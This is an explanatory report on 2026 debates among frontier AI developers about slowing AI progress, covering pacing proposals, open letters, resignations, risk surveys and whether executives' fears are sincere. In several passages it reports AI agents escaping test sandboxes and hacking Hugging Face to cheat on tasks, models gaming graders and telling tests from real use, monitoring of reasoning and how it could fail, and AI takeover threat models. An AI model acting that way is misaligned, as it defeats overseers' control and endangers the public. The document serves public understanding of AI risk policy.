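# AI developers' fears about their own technology, and whether competition prevents restraint

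## Who builds frontier AI, and what would slowing it down mean?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A handful of companies train them. In September 2026 the heads of the leading American companies called for the technology to advance more slowly, because they feared that what the models could do was growing faster than their means of controlling them. They have continued to build it, mainly citing competition. OpenAI, for instance, argues that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

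In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, Martin names four leading companies: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, whose DeepMind division makes Gemini; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. Meta also trains large models, and Nvidia sells the chips that much of the industry runs on. All six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that Chinese companies already produce models near the frontier.

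The field is small partly because entry is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The leading developers are also close together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He estimates that their lead over China is usually six to twelve months at most (reported in Parekh, 2026, *AI*, an issue of a technology newsletter). With gaps that short, a delay of a few months can change who is ahead.

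### How a company makes a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly the units of an artificial neural network affect one another. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them so that the model makes fewer mistakes.

Pretraining comes first. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the network, the model guesses each next fragment, and the algorithm corrects the weights. The standard score for this guessing is perplexity. A perplexity of ten means that the model is on average as unsure of the next fragment as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. (Formally, perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the fragments that actually came next.)

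Further training, called post-training, turns this predictor into something people can use. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, then sets it tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and reinforces the behaviour that scores well. Much of the work on making models behave well happens at this stage, as does a growing part of the work on making them more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent gains had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model answers, whereas earlier gains had come mostly from bigger models and more data. A company that postpones pretraining can therefore keep improving the models it already has.

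Testing follows training, though in practice the two overlap. Developers look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for behaviour they did not intend. Performance in these tests does not reliably predict what a model will do after release, and models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have also each disclosed incidents in which a model under test reached systems outside the test environment. Mascellino counts four at Anthropic alone.

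After that, the company's own staff can start using the model at once, including for research on its successor. Outsiders get access at release, usually through a service the company runs, where classifiers (automatic filters) screen for dangerous requests. Some developers publish the weights instead, and then nobody can recall the model or keep its safeguards in place.

A company could slow any of these steps, but the benefits differ. Holding back a release keeps a dangerous tool from criminals, though it doesn't stop a model from escaping during a test or speeding up work on its successor inside the company. Anyone whose main worry is losing control of AI will want to slow training or internal use rather than release.

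### Alignment, monitoring and recursive self-improvement

Alignment means getting an AI system to act on the goals and values its developers intend. It is separate from capability, since a system can be very good at doing something nobody wanted. A failure of alignment frightened the industry in the summer of 2026. A group of OpenAI's agents (models that act on a computer instead of only answering questions) broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks.

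Monitoring means watching a model's actions and reasoning to catch unwanted behaviour. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. If an agent working on a hard programming problem writes that it will search for the answer key, a second program that reads those steps can raise an alarm before the agent acts. This method requires that the steps stay readable and reflect what the model is really doing, and either condition could fail with a more capable model.

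Recursive self-improvement means AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, so progress compounds. Parekh divides it into three stages. In the first, people design the experiments and write the code with some help from AI. In the second, AI does most of the work under human supervision. In the third, AI designs, trains and tests its successor without human involvement. He places the industry in the second stage. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model.

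One worry is that people would have less time to check each new generation of models. If each generation took twelve months to build, three would take three years. If each one instead halved the time needed for the next, three would take twelve, six and three months, or 21 months in all. Real research also involves waiting for chips and experiments, so build times are unlikely to halve this neatly.

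The term "recursive self-improvement" causes confusion. Lotz uses it for a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance, which is only the final stage of the process. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, uses it for the whole process, which he says has begun across the industry. When he asks for a law to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, he means the final stage, so he can consistently hold that the process is under way and that the final stage is still avoidable.

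### Five measures that people call a slowdown

Politicians, executives and journalists use "slow down" and "pause" for at least five different things.

| Measure | What stops | What continues | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Public access to a new model | Training, testing and use inside the company | The company judges its safeguards ready |
| Delayed training run | The start of one new model | Work on existing models | The new start date arrives |
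| Pacing | Growth in capability beyond an agreed rate or threshold | Training and release within the limit | Nothing, but the limit can rise as safety work advances |
| Pause | Training or release of any more capable model | Use of existing models | A date passes, or someone meets a condition |
| Permanent ban | Building any system above a certain level | AI below that level | Only a repeal |

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced several measures, including a pause in the general release of new frontier models. CNN reported the pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In the essay that disclosed it, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". These positions are compatible because a company can keep developing models while it withholds a finished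 one from the public, in this case until its misuse classifiers improve.

Anthropic also put off its next round of pretraining, which was due to start in November and will now start in January at the earliest, a delay of six weeks or more. It wants the time to protect the weights better and to improve alignment. Constantin reports that no security or safety incident prompted the decision. Such a delay moves the timetable back once, and capability may grow just as fast afterwards.

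Pacing is meant to change the speed of AI development. Under the approach in Amodei's September essay, companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He was explicit that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His November proposals for legislation, which Parekh summarises, contain two pacing measures. The first would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. This would set a minimum time between generations, however quickly AI learns to do research. The second would block the training or deployment of models past a capability threshold unless safety and security had advanced to match.

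Anthropic has started its own waiting period, but it lasts 14 days rather than 60 to 90. During that time, it will not use a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, though it can continue safety and security work with the model. American rivals are only about two or three months apart, so a company that waited that long by itself could risk its position with every generation, whereas a law would impose the same wait on everyone.

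OpenAI's leaders also want pacing, and they favour the gate. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed on November 30 that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people. Altman said in an accompanying statement that the limits "can increase over time", as people gain confidence in safety measures and human abilities grow (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards to pass each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

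Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick. It seems well suited to measuring pretraining but doubtful for everything else. If post-training and extra computing power still supply much of the improvement, a model could become considerably more capable with little change in its underlying network's perplexity. They also don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

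Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want the government to force AI companies to slow down. According to the Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), their bill would halt development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, after which companies would need federal approval to deploy such systems. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some violations. The ban would cover a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. If outperforming people in some fields were enough to meet the first test, the ban could cover systems much closer to today's than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the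 bill, so people within the companies also disagree about whether to pace development or prohibit some of it.

The White House has asked for none of the five. The September accord commits its signatories to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

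Martin attributes the executives' preference for pacing over a pause to a "collective fatalism" in the industry. On this view, someone will eventually build any technology that is possible, so an indefinite halt is impractical, but slowing down a little might give people time to get the safeguards right.

### Three premises and a conclusion

That fatalism is close to a more general argument, which leads many people to conclude that only governments can slow AI down. It has three premises and a conclusion that is supposed to follow from them:

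1. The people who develop frontier AI believe that it carries a grave risk.
2. More time before models become much more capable would reduce that risk.
3. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals without making the world much safer.
4. Therefore voluntary restraint will not hold.

The argument starts from the premise that developers believe their technology is dangerous. They could sincerely believe this and be wrong. But if they do not believe it, competition is not needed to explain why they have not slowed down, and the argument does not apply.

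Whether a slowdown would help depends on how people use the extra time. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because that year's models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

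The premise about slowing alone holds only if the company would lose ground and the world would gain little. The loss of ground is easy to see, since a six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead. The claim about the world's gain assumes that a rival will soon build whatever the cautious company did not. LawAI reasons similarly that if the United States paused and China did not, the danger might simply come from Chinese models instead. Amodei offers a partial rebuttal, which he calls the race to the top. He says that when job candidates choose Anthropic for some responsible practice and tell its competitors so, the competitors become much more interested in that practice. If he is right, one company's caution can make its rivals safer too.

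Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion on their own. They describe a company acting alone, but rivals might voluntarily agree to hold back together. They also leave open how much ground a company would give up for safety, and companies will evidently give up some. OpenAI says that it halted training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and Anthropic has put off its next training run. But six weeks is about a ninth of even the shorter period that Amodei thinks would make a large difference.

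## What do AI executives and researchers say they fear?

In his September essay, Amodei warns that people could lose control of AI systems, that attackers could use AI for hacking or bioterrorism, and that AI could seriously disrupt the economy. The public warnings of 2026 are mostly about losing control. Many of the people who gave them expect AI systems to soon take over much of the research behind new AI systems, and doubt that anyone could then keep up with the results.

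Similar warnings go back several years. In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) reported that few people expected them to stop. That May, many prominent AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement, including Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reproduces the statement, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, collected more than 50,000 signatures for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

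By June 2026 Hassabis was also voicing fears about competition. He told a Stanford audience that the technology was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and that he feared a "race to the bottom" among the top companies (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). The same month, Anthropic asked the major developers to consider a coordinated pause, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*.

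### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Semafor reported that Altman told a podcast the break-in was "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally" and that OpenAI had stopped training the model involved.

The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict how much this would speed up AI development, but the signatories see "a real risk" that capabilities will grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may therefore need a way to gain time. But they say that competition strongly discourages any one company or country from slowing down by itself, and that nobody yet has a way to slow the whole frontier at once.

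The signatories' only request is that the US government support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of its own development. These tools would have to show whether a company or country had slowed down, since otherwise its rivals would have little reason to do the same. The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan (2026) that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

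The open letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. The signers included Amodei; Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Mark Chen, its chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. Musk's xAI was the one conspicuous absence, according to the blogger Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

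Those are very senior names, but they are a small part of the workforce. On the evening of July 28 Andrew Trask compared the list with headcounts from LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz reproduces the results:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
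| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

Even if all 1,324 later signatories had worked at these three companies, the total would have reached only about 5%. A missing signature reveals little about anyone's opinion. The headcounts include salespeople and lawyers, some employees may not have heard of the letter in time, and others may have agreed with it but preferred not to say so publicly. Mowshowitz thinks that the organisers concentrated on senior staff. The list is good evidence about the people who run research at these companies but weak evidence about their other employees.

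It is also hard to tell from a signature what the signatory fears. The text does not mention extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of that outcome, accused the authors of "softpedaling". He complained that a phrase like "emerging risks" could cover anything from today's security failures to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that they were being vague but thinks this was the right choice, because it meant people with quite different views could sign.

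The comments that signatories posted alongside their names, all in a personal capacity, support what he said. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that people must coordinate to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He still signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the tools would not become sprawling or excessive.

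OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, but OpenAI was more guarded. It said the world might need to pace development "at some point in the future", while Anthropic said its own research already pointed to the need for such tools. On July 29, Altman told reporters that he had discussed the "need" for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

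### Coxon's resignation

People at the companies became much blunter in September. On September 6 Pachocki wrote in a blog post that racing towards self-improving AI was risky, and that he favoured voluntary steps and binding rules to slow it down. Two days later Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. Coxon, 27, had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

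Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express their fear in private. He thought neither of his former employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, was behaving responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff do understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as careful. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he complained that the safety work at both companies is inadequate to the pressure around it, not that it is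 fake.

The post reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Fortune (2026), in an article on why the post had spread so widely, pointed out that more senior people had made much the same case at least four times since 2023.

Within a day, two of Coxon's former colleagues, both still at Anthropic, confirmed his claim about what other people believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was doing what it could, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* printed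 his reply in full.

Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI models, said that human extinction, or something comparably bad, could happen in the next few years. He stressed that he was not writing for the company. He wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align their systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies continue because of commercial pressure and because they fear that less responsible competitors would get there first.

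Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The people who signed the July letter were senior, which fits this, but that could also be because the organisers approached senior people first. An anonymous poll of staff by rank would be a much better test. The replies do show that the person in charge of alignment science at a leading company holds the belief Coxon described and was willing to give a number for it under his own name.

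### The endorsements of September 12

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday, September 12. According to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, Amodei wrote in a personal capacity. Still, it seems fair to treat the essay as company policy too, since it commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and the company's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, followed it the same day with a call for a national law on testing frontier models.

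His fear was more concrete and more immediate than Coxon's. The Hugging Face agents had done little damage, but he thought a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could have been catastrophic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expected the damage to grow from there if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. He gave no probability for any of this.

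Amodei's rivals responded within hours. Musk wrote on X, "Dario is right", and repeated his view that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) is more dangerous to humanity than nuclear weapons. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and said that OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that pacing would be needed at some point in the future.

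Hassabis was the most reserved. "The details need working through", he wrote, but "the direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). None of the three committed to a particular speed. Altman later said that progress would still be rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", since monitoring a system and making a proper case that it is safe both take significant resources. He added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to Huamani's Associated Press round-up, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

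### Christiano and Hinton

Paul Christiano delivered the Hinton Lectures, a series hosted by the Nobel laureate and AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, in Toronto from November 9 to 11, 2026. He opened by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI, where he invented the method of training models from human feedback, and he had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

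Unlike most people who use the term "takeover", he defined it. In a takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The definition doesn't include mass deaths, but Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying that many people would quite likely die during the transition or soon after it.

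In a podcast released on November 16, Christiano, speaking as a private citizen (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), put the chance of an AI takeover within the next year at about 10%. He put it near 50% over three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). He also gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year if there is no slowdown. If a takeover requires such a system, and both one-year estimates rest on the same assumptions, they imply a roughly 30% chance that the system, if built, would take over in that year.

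The danger he described comes from how developers train their models. Training rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping people, and he is concerned that models are learning to game the grading. He said on the podcast that better graders should help for the next few generations, but he did not think any single current approach was more likely than not to keep superintelligence under control. He wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets from theft. "I think they should stop that right now", he said, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. His position goes well beyond anything proposed by OpenAI, whose foundation's board he sits on.

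Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton told a Toronto audience that superintelligence was closer than he had expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Hinton is a university professor and does not speak for an AI company.

### What surveys of researchers find

People who give public warnings may not be typical of their field, because they chose to speak. Surveys should give a more representative picture. The best-known ones come from AI Impacts, a research group that polls people who publish at major machine-learning conferences.

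In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median respondent put a 5% chance on AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. When AI Impacts asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI and this causing such an outcome, the median rose to 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the narrower question should have produced the lower number. The estimate doubled with different wording, which suggests that many respondents had no settled figure.

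The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 participants. One version of the question asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Half of them answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% to bring the mean up to 16.2%. Either figure is a defensible summary of the responses, but the researchers did not agree with each other.

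The answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports answers to an adapted version of the question from people attending an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, and their mean was 50.5%. People who attend an event on existential risk are presumably more worried than most, but the slight change in wording and the considerable advances in AI since 2023 may also have affected their answers.

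*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey, found that many highly skilled AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) This unfamiliarity may partly explain the low medians, which could justify giving more weight to safety specialists. However, people often specialize in safety because they are already worried, so their higher estimates may reflect that earlier worry as well as what they learned in the field.

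*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) poses the 2023 question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Their median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human experts. Since models learn from what people have written, their agreement probably reflects overlapping training data, and it adds little independent evidence about the risk.

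### Why the numbers are hard to compare

The 10% estimates from Hubinger, Christiano and the models refer to different risks. Hubinger estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. Christiano estimated the chance that AI takes control within one year, whether or not most people survive. The models' estimate covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, with no deadline.

Differences in time period are easier to adjust for. If the probability of an event over *n* years is *P*, and the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*). A 10% risk over ten years is therefore 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year.

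| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability | Yearly risk, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference authors, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Not calculable |
| Conference authors, 2023 (another version) | Extinction | 100 years | Mean 14.4% | About 0.16% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Death of all humans | 10 years | Above 10% | Above 1% |
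| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | About 10% | About 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if companies do not act | 3 years | Near 50% | About 21% |

The 100-year figure comes from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The percentage is close to Hubinger's, but spread evenly over 100 years, it is less than a sixth of his per year.

Spreading the risk evenly over the years is doubtful, because most people who fear AI think the danger will be greatest around the time systems overtake human abilities and much lower before then. If Christiano assumed the same inaction in both of his estimates, they imply a rising risk, with 10% in the first year and roughly 25% in each of the next two. A conference author in 2023 who thought superintelligence was fifty years off could have agreed with Hubinger about how dangerous it would be and still given a tiny figure for the coming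 decade.

The difference between the events is harder to adjust for. An AI system that killed everyone would presumably have taken over first, so a takeover should be at least as likely as an extinction caused by a system nobody can control. How much more likely depends on what the systems do once they are in charge, which is conjecture. The word "catastrophe" covers both of these events and also Amodei's botnet, which could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage without killing anyone or putting AI in charge of anything.

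Forecasters also assume different things about what people will do. Christiano's 50% applies if the companies fail to act, and his estimate would presumably be lower if they did act. Someone else may give a low estimate because they are confident that governments will step in. That person could still think the technology is very dangerous and support the same policies as Christiano.

Lists of individual estimates leave out most of this information. *The AI Risk Spectrum* collects several estimates of the probability of "doom", all made before the events of 2026. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, gives the highest, at 99.9%. Musk is at 10–30%, Amodei at 10–25% and Hinton at 10–20%, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is below 0.01%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that "doom" means extinction to some of these people and permanent disempowerment to others. Different definitions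 alone could not explain the gap of four orders of magnitude between LeCun and Yampolskiy, so the two must also disagree about what AI is likely to do.

### The industry's dissenters

LeCun is unusual in rejecting the danger almost entirely. He has long argued that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. If he is right, alarm about their successors is premature. Hassabis shares some of that doubt. Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that he gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence within the decade, and not from models built exactly like today's. He nevertheless backed a slower pace eight months later. Someone who is unsure how AI will reach human level can still want more time to prepare for it, and an AI system doesn't need to match people at everything to break into computers.

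Most of the other dissenters object to the remedy. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown in September, arguing that each company already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at "the pace required to train its models safely". He said companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. This argument is reasonable for ordinary accidents, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. It is much weaker for the events that Hubinger and Christiano describe, because a company cannot pay damages larger than its own value, and nobody would be left to sue it after an extinction. So Zuckerberg's position depends on the worst outcomes being very unlikely, or on the measures that prevent small accidents also preventing large ones.

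Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that each company should hold a product back until it is confident that the market would appreciate it. He argued that the industry needs no new laws because "the market forces are already there", and that it can have both innovation and safety. Customers can punish a company for selling an unreliable product, but they have less influence over a model that causes trouble before its release, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did while OpenAI was testing them internally.

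Zuckerberg fears that a few companies will control the technology. In July he objected that discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", and argued that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions". His chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier* the same day. Four days before that letter came out, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, had signed another, organised by Microsoft. They argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, whereas openly published weights let many more researchers find and fix flaws. OpenAI later signed the Microsoft letter, and it has also signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

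Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, read Amodei's essay as an attempt to stop open-source AI and concentrate "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing" for the sake of alignment and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but insisted that a "handful of entities" must not control the process. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agrees that controlling something more intelligent than humanity would be "an immense challenge", but thinks Anthropic is making this harder by treating Claude too much like a person.

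Other critics accept the fears for the sake of argument and ask why the companies have not acted on them. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said of the chief executives who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, "It is their company. They could just stop."

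## Are the stated fears sincere?

Sinofsky's remark implies that people who feared their own product would stop making it. The leading companies have not stopped, so critics look for other reasons why executives talk this way. One is advertising, since warning that a technology could end the world makes it seem powerful, which attracts customers and investors. Another is regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they govern. Here, the warnings could lead to rules that shut out smaller competitors. Or the executives may believe what they say.

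These explanations predict different behaviour:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | People give up money or position over the danger, and are at least as worried in private as in public | Companies fight rules that would reduce the danger |
| Advertising | Warnings come with product launches and flatter the product | Warnings that predate any product, or that put buyers off |
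| Regulatory capture | Companies ask for rules they already meet and attack cheap or open rivals | Companies oppose rules that would hurt rivals more, or slow down before any rule exists |

Some of the evidence fits more than one explanation. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which admirers called a "generational leap". Pachocki published his warning three days later. Two days after that, OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The timing is weak evidence about whether the warning was sincere, because a marketing campaign would look like this, but a researcher frightened by a new capability would also speak up when it arrived.

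### What people have given up

Costly signals are more useful because they require sacrifices that someone who was only pretending would not make. By Bayes' rule, after a person acts, we should multiply the odds that they are sincere by P(act | sincere) / P(act | pretending), so even a dramatic act is weak evidence if a pretender would probably have done the same.

Coxon's resignation does well on this test. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest (become theirs to keep), and he left after four, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of worried researchers in his position would resign this way, but only 0.5% of unworried ones. The ratio is then ten, and someone who was 50% confident in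 his sincerity should become about 91% confident. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which might gain if Anthropic did badly, but he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). If so, someone persuaded Coxon to bear the loss or compensated him for it. The plan would make little sense as advertising, since Coxon said Anthropic was gambling with people's lives just as it prepared to sell shares to the public. It would make more sense as a way to frighten politicians into passing a law.

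Coxon's sacrifice is evidence only of his own sincerity, though, and his post was mostly about what other people believe. Hubinger, Marks and Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, backed him up but kept their jobs. Benton called his account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Speaking up was less of a sacrifice than resigning, but it still carried risk. Hubinger made a statement his employer would not want future shareholders to read when he said publicly that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

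OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 is much weaker evidence. On September 11, Altman said that, with so much happening in safety, this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He added that OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to wait:

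- In the second quarter of 2026 PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, had already moved its realistic date for a listing from late 2026 to mid- or late 2027. It thought investors would first want to see how $1.15 trillion in infrastructure obligations could turn into cash.
- Morningstar's *OpenAI missed multiple revenue targets* also gave reasons to doubt a 2026 listing.
- By June, advisers were recommending a delay because technology markets were volatile and SpaceX's shares had done badly after their own record listing, The Decoder reported. OpenAI was making heavy losses, and the number of ChatGPT users had stalled.
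- Altman never seemed keen on the job. In December 2025 he said he was "0%" excited to be the chief executive of a public company, according to Fortune (2025).

In Altman's favour, he had linked the listing to AI progress before September's alarm. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* quotes a message in which he told employees that self-improving AI might delay the listing. The world could change in surprising ways, he wrote, and there "might be good reasons to be a private company during that time". Morningstar argues that waiting could also hurt OpenAI, because investors will judge it by the standard Anthropic sets if Anthropic lists first.

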